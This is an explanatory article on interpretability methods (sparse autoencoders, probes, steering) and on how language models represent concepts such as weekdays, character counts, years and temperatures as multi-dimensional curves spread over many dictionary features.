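# Measuring concepts in neural networks that are not single sparse features

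## Dictionary features and what it takes to measure a concept

A neural network, such as a large language model, turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and the intermediate numbers carry information that may not appear in the output. Interpretability researchers study these numbers, often to measure whether and how strongly the network represents a given concept (the past tense, the Golden Gate Bridge, a dangerous request) while it processes an input. The network acquires such concepts in training, which adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the outputs are right, so nobody knows in advance where to look for them. To measure the past tense, a researcher has to find a quantity inside the network that rises and falls with it, then show that this quantity tracks the past tense itself and not something that usually accompanies it.

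The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a long list of directions and describes each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a dictionary feature. Because of how networks store information, some concepts match one dictionary feature well, but many do not.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers called the activation, with a few hundred entries in a small model and many thousands in a large one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these activations form a residual stream, and each layer reads the current activation and adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes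 the activation at any layer as the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added.

Looking for a concept in a single neuron, one entry of the activation h, mostly fails because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds instead to a direction φ, a list of numbers as long as h. The projection φ·h (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed) then approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to h makes the network behave as if there were more of it. The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept works this way, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weak version is that only some concepts do.

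Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week, which some models place on a circle. They argue that the weak version, which covers only some concepts, is close to unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that a failed concept is not one of them. They propose tying every claim to one model, one location in it, one definition of the concept and one dataset. The definition can matter a great deal. They recount an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a model trained on records of the board game Othello represented the board linearly, but relative to the player. A linear classifier that read the model's activations reached 99% accuracy when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone". The same kind of classifier reached only 62–75% when the labels were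 "black" and "white", which on its own would look like evidence against a linear representation.

According to a second hypothesis, superposition, networks represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. A space of 500 dimensions can hold only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few concepts are present at any one time, a network can use the larger set with only a little interference. Superposition would explain why neurons respond to unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point to work showing that such mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

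### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, it should be possible to recover the set from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this by minimising, on average over a large collection of activations,

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = ReLU(Wh + b).

Here h is the activation. The columns of D are the dictionary features, usually several times as many as the entries in h, and z lists the strength of each feature. The encoder, W and b, computes these strengths from h, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The product Dz is the reconstruction, and the first term is its squared distance from h. The second term penalizes the sum of the strengths, with weight λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Every column of D has length 1, because otherwise tiny strengths and very long columns could give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

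Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (2.2, 1.6), and there are three features: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1). Strengths of 1 on d₁ and 2 on d₂ rebuild it exactly, because 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Strengths of 2.2 on d₁ and 1.6 on d₃ also rebuild it, but the penalty is smaller for d₁ with d₂ because those strengths add up to 3 instead of 3.8. With λ = 0.32, the exact reconstruction from d₁ and d₂ has a penalty of 0.32 × 3 = 0.96 and no squared error. Lowering both strengths by 0.1, to 0.9 and 1.9, adds a squared error of 0.032 but reduces the penalty to 0.896, so the total falls to 0.928. The strengths that minimise the total therefore understate how strongly both features are present, which is called shrinkage. Top-K SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each activation.

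Each SAE design depends on its own assumptions about concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE with ReLU can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others, while a Top-K SAE assumes that all concepts take up the same number of dimensions. An SAE can miss a concept that doesn't fit its assumptions, even if the network represents that concept well.

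Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A feature for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is helpful, or into features that detect just the word itself, which is less helpful. Either way, the number of features for a concept depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose.

Feature absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, which penalizes using two features where one would do. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for "starts with S" does not fire on the word "short" because the feature for "short" already includes part of the S direction, so a detector based on the S feature would miss that word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a softer form, in which a specific feature such as "tennis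 racket" gradually weakens the general feature "tennis" as it grows stronger, and reports both forms in SAEs trained on visual data. The soft form is a particular problem for measurement because the general feature still fires, but its strength no longer correctly reflects how strongly the concept is present.

The same network can also yield different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

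### Probes, differences of means and steering

An SAE finds its features without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents. A probe starts with a chosen concept. The researcher collects activations from inputs with and without the concept and fits a simple classifier to them, usually a logistic regression, which computes w·h + b for each activation vector h and converts the result into a probability. If the classifier succeeds, the concept can be read from the activations, but *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee a consistent direction along which one could change the concept.

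An even simpler method is a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Suppose activations have two entries, the first tracking anger and the second formality. Two angry texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and two calm texts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The difference, (3, 1), is mostly anger, but it includes some formality because the angry texts happened to be more formal. As a result, a very formal, calm text at (1, 7) scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 7 = 10, while an informal, angry one at (3, 0) scores only 9. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in real models, where factors that co-occur in the contrasting data contaminate the direction.

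Steering uses a direction to change the network's behavior. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength, and observes the output. The direction can come from a probe, a difference of means or an SAE. For example, when researchers amplified a dictionary feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

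Two scores are common in this literature. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely a reconstruction matches the original activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the activations' average squared distance from their mean. A perfect reconstruction gets 1, and one that always returns the mean gets 0. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures a detector's performance as the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still need a new detection threshold for every new kind of text.

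### How a concept can fail to be one feature

Some concepts need several dimensions. If the days of the week are arranged on a circle, for example, each day's position takes two numbers, so the strength of a single feature can't distinguish all seven. Other concepts are spread over many dictionary features, each of which fires on only part of the concept's range, so measuring any one of them misses the rest. A concept can also extend over many tokens. Flattery may be detectable only in a whole response, but an ordinary SAE processes one position at a time. Finally, some concepts are attitudes towards a content. A model can process the sentence "the bridge is closed" as true, as a line in a story or as another person's mistake, and a feature that fires on closed bridges may fire in all three cases. These problems can occur together, and each requires a different kind of measurement method.

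### Four tests

Whatever the instrument, four questions decide how far to trust its reading:

1. Does the reading predict the concept on new data?
2. Does it survive distribution shift, that is, data of a different kind from the data that the researcher built it on?
3. Does intervening on it change the network's behaviour as expected?
4. Does it respond to this concept and not to a correlated one?

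The test on new data is the easiest to run, but it needs a control. A flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and comparing the two probes' scores. Distribution shift is a harder test for most methods, because a direction fitted to one kind of text may reflect patterns specific to that text.

Intervention matters because a network can hold information that it never uses. Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a representation forms from the claim that later computation relies on it, and a probe supports only the first claim. Interventions can also be ambiguous. If removing a direction changes nothing, the network may have another copy of the information. If turning a feature up works only at many times its normal strength, the effect may be weak evidence of how the network normally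 operates.

Researchers pay the least attention to the question about correlated concepts. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a checklist applied to SAE features, notes that they rarely check whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals. All four tests also require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether the concept is present. This is easy to get for the past tense, but there is no accepted source of it for a model's goals.

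### Steering one concept and moving others

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran the test on correlated concepts, using sentences whose correct labels they knew. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). It produced 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. By choosing which training sentences to keep, they could set the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, anywhere from 0 to 1. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

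To test detection, they took the feature whose strength correlated best with the label for each concept value, then measured that correlation again on test sentences in which the concepts varied independently. Probes beat the SAE features by a wide margin. Most methods, including probes, got worse once the correlation between concepts in the training data passed 0.5. Most features responded to only one concept, which is encouraging, but each concept was spread over many features. For most of the SAEs, a classifier that used only a few features kept improving as more were added, up to about ten.

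Steering gave a much worse result. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature with the largest estimated effect on it and set that feature to five times its maximum strength in the training data. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the summed changes in all values of the other three concepts. The table gives the mean score, with the best single score in brackets. SSAE stands for sparse shift autoencoder, a variant that learns from differences between pairs of activations.

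| SAE type | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) |

A score of 0.30 means that the side effects together were more than three times the intended effect, but that sum covers seven to nine other values, so a typical single side effect was somewhat under half the intended one. This is still a lot of leakage for concepts as distinct as tense and domain. Neither confounded training data nor poor reconstruction can be the main cause, because the scores are about as low at a correlation of 0.1 as at 0.9, and the ReLU SAEs had an FVE of about 0.99 on both models.

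Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² (the share of variation that the sum predicts) between 0.93 and 1.00. They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces, and that the rest of the network still turns a change in one subspace into changes in several concepts. Researchers therefore still need to measure what each direction does to the output, even when they have shown that the directions do not overlap.

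The final-layer probes are unlikely to explain the leakage between concepts, since each was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. But that check used ordinary sentences, and the probes may be less reliable when steering pushes activations to five times a feature's maximum. The sentences came from a narrow grammar with only four concepts, all categorical. The selectivity scores cover only SAE features, so it remains unknown whether a probe direction or a difference of means would leak less. The experiment also steered one feature per concept, which is common practice, although the detection results had already indicated that closer to ten were needed.

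## Days of the week and character counts: concepts stored as curves

Suppose a language model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are 360°/7, or about 51°, apart. The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so it cannot distinguish the two days in each pair. Tilting the direction 13° towards Tuesday gives seven different values, but Monday and Tuesday are then only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 on the circle, and Sunday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding a second projection, along a perpendicular direction in the plane of the circle, distinguishes all seven days and preserves their order and spacing.

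### Irreducible features

Two unrelated concepts also need two numbers, so we need a criterion for when several dimensions form one concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits this list into two parts, a and b, that are either separable or a mixture. They are separable if they are statistically independent (p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)), as the latitude and longitude of place names might be. They are a mixture if the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap and b is always zero in one group. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one could be active at a time.

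If a point on the unit circle has a first coordinate of 0.62, its second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two coordinates are not independent. No straight line covers much of the circle either.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turn them into two indices:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation, where mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other. The mixture index M is the largest share of active inputs that fits inside a narrow band, over all choices of v and c, with ε set to 0.1. If the seven days are equally common and lie exactly at the corners of a heptagon, the band can cover at most two of them, so M is 2/7, or about 0.29. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. Both indices describe only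 the distribution of activations, so a shape with a high S and a low M could still play no part in the network's computation.

### Finding circles and intervening on them

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for such features. An SAE could rebuild a circle from very few features, but several would have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It is more likely to learn many features that point in different directions within the circle's plane, with small angles between neighbours. The researchers therefore grouped the SAE's features by the angles between them, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and computed both indices on the result.

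In GPT-2, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a score combining the two indices. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Few of the other high-scoring groups had a clear meaning, and Engels and colleagues could not determine whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

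Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" test whether models use the circles. Combining seven days with seven durations gives 49 prompts, and combining twelve months with twelve durations gives 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

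GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a clean shape doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. For the other two models, the researchers trained a probe to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

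The dictionary features also helped to locate the plane. At layer 8 of Mistral, a probe restricted to the plane from the SAE scored −2.01, slightly worse than the −2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the activations. The score is the original answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) minus the new answer's, so lower is better. But when the researchers used the same two probes at layer 6, the SAE probe scored −2.32 and the direct probe 0.03. A forum post, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026), likewise reports a cleaner weekday circle from dictionary features than from raw activations in Gemma-2-2b.

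### Counting characters in a line

Unlike days of the week, character counts have a natural order and many more values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to determine the length of the current line, the usual width and whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

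A linear regression on the activations predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. This shows that activations along some direction rise with the count, but not that a single direction captures the whole representation. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them.

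Ten dictionary features each cover a stretch of this curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the stretches get wider at higher counts. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them. Together, the features reconstruct the curve well, with slight kinks, but each is zero over most of the range.

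A curve that bends through six dimensions lets a model keep neighbouring character counts apart at similar magnitudes and compare two counts by rotation. A straight line would need either a very large range of magnitudes or very small gaps to hold 150 distinguishable values, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

This comparison happens in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and each earlier activation by another, then takes the inner product of each pair. The larger the result, the more the head draws on that earlier token. The line-breaking computation goes roughly as follows:

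1. Heads in the first two layers add up token lengths since the last newline. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, and their sum is curved.
2. Newline tokens hold the width of the line they end, on a similar curve.
3. A "boundary head" rotates the two curves against each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then draws strongly on the newline when the current line is nearly full.
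4. Other boundary heads use different offsets. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum over several heads distinguishes them.
5. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the likely next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't.

To see how the rotation works, suppose both curves were plain circles on which each character is worth 2°. A width of 50 is at 100°, and a count of 42 at 84°. A head that rotates counts by 16° brings the two together, and their inner product is cos(0°) = 1. At a count of 12 the angle between them is 60° and the inner product is only 0.5. The same rotation gives a peak at 72 characters when lines are 80 wide, so one head works for every width. With counts and widths on straight lines, the inner product would be proportional to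 count times width, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two match. (The real curves bend more sharply, so the match falls off faster.)

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace at an early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, within the same six dimensions, changed whether Haiku broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, draws the attention of counting heads away from the previous newline. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the line-break prediction, as did inserting a few other strings associated with code. Most of the 180 two-character strings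 they tried had only a moderate effect. A measure of line length based on these heads would presumably be wrong in the same cases.

How much a model depends on the curve may vary with line width. In an experiment from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing the character-count subspace had little effect at shorter widths but raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150.

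Gurnee and colleagues first made little progress finding the mechanism with probes, partly because they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The dictionary features led them to the right quantities, but they had to test the features on artificial text to work out what each one did. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar difficulty in open models, where automatically generated descriptions of SAE features often miss the features' role in counting.

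### Steering along the curve

Steering with a difference of means moves an activation in a straight line. On the weekday circle, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where no day is clearly represented. Halfway along, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares these straight paths with paths along the curve.

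Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. Moving along the curve shifted probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while moving in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours, which they call teleportation.

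The table shows two comparisons. The first is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of outputs. The second is the total distance of the steered outputs from that curve, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
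| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Some of this advantage is built in, because the curved path passes through the average activation for each answer, where we would expect natural outputs. But Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a smooth path of outputs, and the resulting paths followed the activation curve much more closely than a straight line did. The method needs labels to fit the curve, although *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead uses a curve learned from unlabelled activations. Other researchers have steered models' beliefs along curves.

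A smooth curve can be drawn through seven averages whether or not the points between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that they do, since "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

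Gupta and colleagues also found that steering at layer 2 changed the output in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change in between. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed came from steering at layer 28, close to the output, where changing the activation affects the token probabilities fairly directly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that the steps come partly from the weekday tokens, and that their results may not apply to concepts with continuous values, such as colour.

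In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that the surrounding text shifts the activations for all seven days together. Activations for the same day were therefore scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. To remove the shift, they substituted each of the seven days into the same text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. An angle measured from a fixed centre could therefore give the wrong day in real text even though the circle is intact.

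### Adding months in base ten

Engels and colleagues argued that the circles are the basic units of computation in calendar arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire study, found that Llama 3.1 8B computes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not use the obvious mechanism of rotating six months around the circle from August.

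The addition happens at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the word "August" throughout the network, but they reliably found a circle for the answer at the last token only from layers 22–25. They also swapped activations between prompts, within subspaces they had trained to carry the answer. Inserting the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. Inserting the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, 63% of these swaps into addition prompts produced the correct sum, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

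The model also represents the sum on circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The position on each circle represents the sum's remainder after division by that circle's period. In the example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the model adds 6 and 8 by computing the sum's remainders in parallel: 0 on the circle of period 2, 4 on the circle of period 5 and 4 on the circle of period 10. Together with those on the larger circles, these remainders identify the sum as 14.

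Feucht and colleagues traced most of the computation in this layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its feed-forward part. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others left it at 86%. Steering along the number circles also changed the answers to calendar questions, but only at ten times the circles' normal size, so the circles may not be the whole mechanism.

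These results are compatible with the earlier interventions on the weekday circle, which changed the starting day before the model had added anything. But they show that such an intervention proves little about how the model then adds. Later layers took the day from the circle, but in Llama 3.1 8B they apparently converted it to a number instead of rotating it.

### Is a circle still linear?

A common objection is that these curves don't contradict the linear representation hypothesis. Every point on the weekday circle is a weighted sum of two fixed directions, cos(θ)v₁ + sin(θ)v₂, and ordinary linear probes can read both weights. Engels and colleagues accept this. They call the circle linear because it lies in a flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. The character-count curve also lies in a flat subspace, one with six dimensions. The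 curves are therefore evidence against the idea that every concept has one direction. Linear methods still work once researchers know which subspace to examine, and some methods learn the subspace directly.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a more serious counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Recurrent networks process a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. The smallest networks marked each token's position by magnitude instead of direction.

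Suppose the first token has strength 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The network then stores the sequence A, B, A as 1.01 times A's direction plus 0.1 times B's. The value along A's direction, 1.01, combines the strengths of the first and third tokens, and no other direction isolates the third. To recover the sequence, the network outputs the strongest token, subtracts it, and repeats with what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each token has to be removed before the next can be read.

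Three accounts of how the network stores a sequence were tested. In the first, each position has its own subspace. In the second, each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. In the third, each position has its own magnitude. The test for each account was to edit the stored state to change particular tokens, then check whether the network repeated the edited sequence.

| Size of state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude per position |
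| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the smallest networks, only the edits based on magnitude worked, probably because the state has too little space for a separate direction for each symbol in each position. With 30 symbols and nine positions, that would take 270 distinguishable directions in a state with 48 or 64 entries, while the onion needs only 30. In networks with 64 entries, both linear and non-linear probes failed to decode the whole sequence at once, and only probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

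The larger networks had enough room to store each position in its own subspace, and they did so. The magnitude-based edits worked on them too, so a successful edit does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues did not test any large language models, but suspect that these could learn similar codes because they also have to fit many concepts into a limited space. Onion representations suit retrieving items in a fixed order, and would be much less useful to a model that needs to look up any item at any time.

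## Years and temperatures: one concept spread over many dictionary features

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten dictionary features together cover the curve that represents character counts, and none of them measures the count on its own. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Across the nine concepts they examined, including years, temperatures, ages and colours, SAEs typically spread a concept over many more features than its shape has dimensions. If SAEs usually treat such concepts this way, measuring one requires working out which features belong together and then combining them.

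### Activations as sums of points

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation h as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept that is present:

h = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the concepts i in S.

Here S is the small set of concepts present in the input, mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i, and fᵢ maps that point into activation space. The sentence "It reached 95 degrees in July 1936" would add one point from each of the temperature, month and year manifolds.

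If every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at zero, then a point on it is fᵢ(mᵢ) = zᵢdᵢ, a strength times a fixed direction, and the sum becomes h = Σ zᵢdᵢ. This special case of the model is the strong linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a working assumption and don't claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

A manifold has two relevant dimensions, the number of coordinates needed to fix a position on it and the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it. A circle needs one coordinate, the angle, but spans a two-dimensional subspace. A helix also needs one coordinate, but its subspace has three dimensions. The dimension of the subspace determines the minimum number of features needed to rebuild the whole shape.

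### Three ways to cover a circle

Feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so two perpendicular directions reach only a quarter of the weekday circle, while three directions 120° apart reach all of it. If the circle has radius 1 and the first direction points at Monday, Tuesday is 1.07 times the first direction plus 0.90 times the second, and Wednesday is 0.34 times the first plus 1.13 times the second. This is compact capture, in which a small, fixed group of features rebuilds every point on the manifold. The formal definition allows only as many features as the subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle, but non-negative strengths make a third necessary. Together the three strengths give the day exactly, but the first feature is active on five of the seven days, so a researcher who looked at it alone would struggle to name it.

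With seven features, the SAE can instead use one for each day. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering. Each feature covers its own patch of the manifold, with little overlap. These features are easy to label, but their strengths no longer show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday; only the angles between their directions do. Representing a continuous concept this way also takes many features. When only one of seven evenly spaced directions can be active, the largest reconstruction error on the circle is 0.43, and using 14 directions roughly halves it.

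In dilution, the intermediate case, several features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of features is often about ten times the dimension of the subspace. With 20 features that each cover a third of the circle, for instance, six or seven would be active on any given day. Each feature's strength then depends partly on how the SAE happens to split the representation among neighbouring features, so it is a poor measure of the concept.

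The sparsity penalty favours one feature per day, because the strengths then always add up to 1, compared with an average of 1.64 for the three shared directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a concept's activations fill a sphere evenly and the penalty is not too large, adding another direction to a complete set of perpendicular ones always lowers the best achievable loss. The proof covers SAEs that penalize the sum of strengths, not Top-K SAEs. The paper also proves that if an SAE can use only k features at once on a d-dimensional concept, with k smaller than d, the number of features must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) as the permitted error ε shrinks. In Mistral 7B, 77 features responded to month names, and the 12 most important accounted for only 28% of their total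 strength.

### Tests on known shapes and on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first built data with known manifolds to see which regime SAEs end up in. They used 48 manifolds, with six variants of each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). Each manifold lay in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each sample was the sum of points from four of them. They then trained Top-K SAEs with 512 features on two million samples, with k between 3 and 25.

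The test for compact capture selects features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explains the most remaining variance in a manifold. It then reconstructs the manifold from only those features and computes the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Under compact capture, the FVE should be close to 1 once the number of selected features equals the dimension of the subspace. Capture was best at k near 4, the number of manifolds in each sample. At lower k, unrelated manifolds shared features. At higher k, redundant features became active and the SAE moved into dilution.

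Even the best setting presumably fell far short of capturing the manifolds completely, because four manifolds have an average of 10.5 dimensions in total, and four active features cannot span that many. The benchmark is also easier than a real model in one respect, because its 48 manifolds have 126 dimensions in total and would just fit into the space without superposition, although their random orientations make them overlap somewhat.

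In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained five kinds of SAE on activations from layer 19:

- a standard SAE with a penalty on the sum of strengths
- Top-K
- BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features over a batch
- JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size

The dictionaries had roughly 33,000 or 66,000 features, and the main analysis kept only SAEs with an FVE above 0.85. For most concepts, the activations came from a single template, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with the temperature varied across 150 values, or "The date is", followed by one of 199 years.

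The FVE for a concept kept rising as the researchers added features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the dimension of the concept's subspace. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. But the published curve averages over concepts and SAE types, so it doesn't show whether temperature, whose manifold is nearly straight, is diluted as much as years, whose manifold is a helix.

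The dilution is visible in individual features. Most SAEs learned some year features that follow the last digit, repeating every ten years, and others that indicate the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 can't distinguish 1917 from 1987, and a feature for the 1980s can't distinguish 1981 from 1987, so reading the year requires both kinds. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one feature that fires for cold weather, at one end of the manifold, and another that fires for extreme heat, at the other end. An increase in the heat feature could be a useful sign of high temperatures, but the feature can't distinguish 20 from 40 degrees if it is zero at both.

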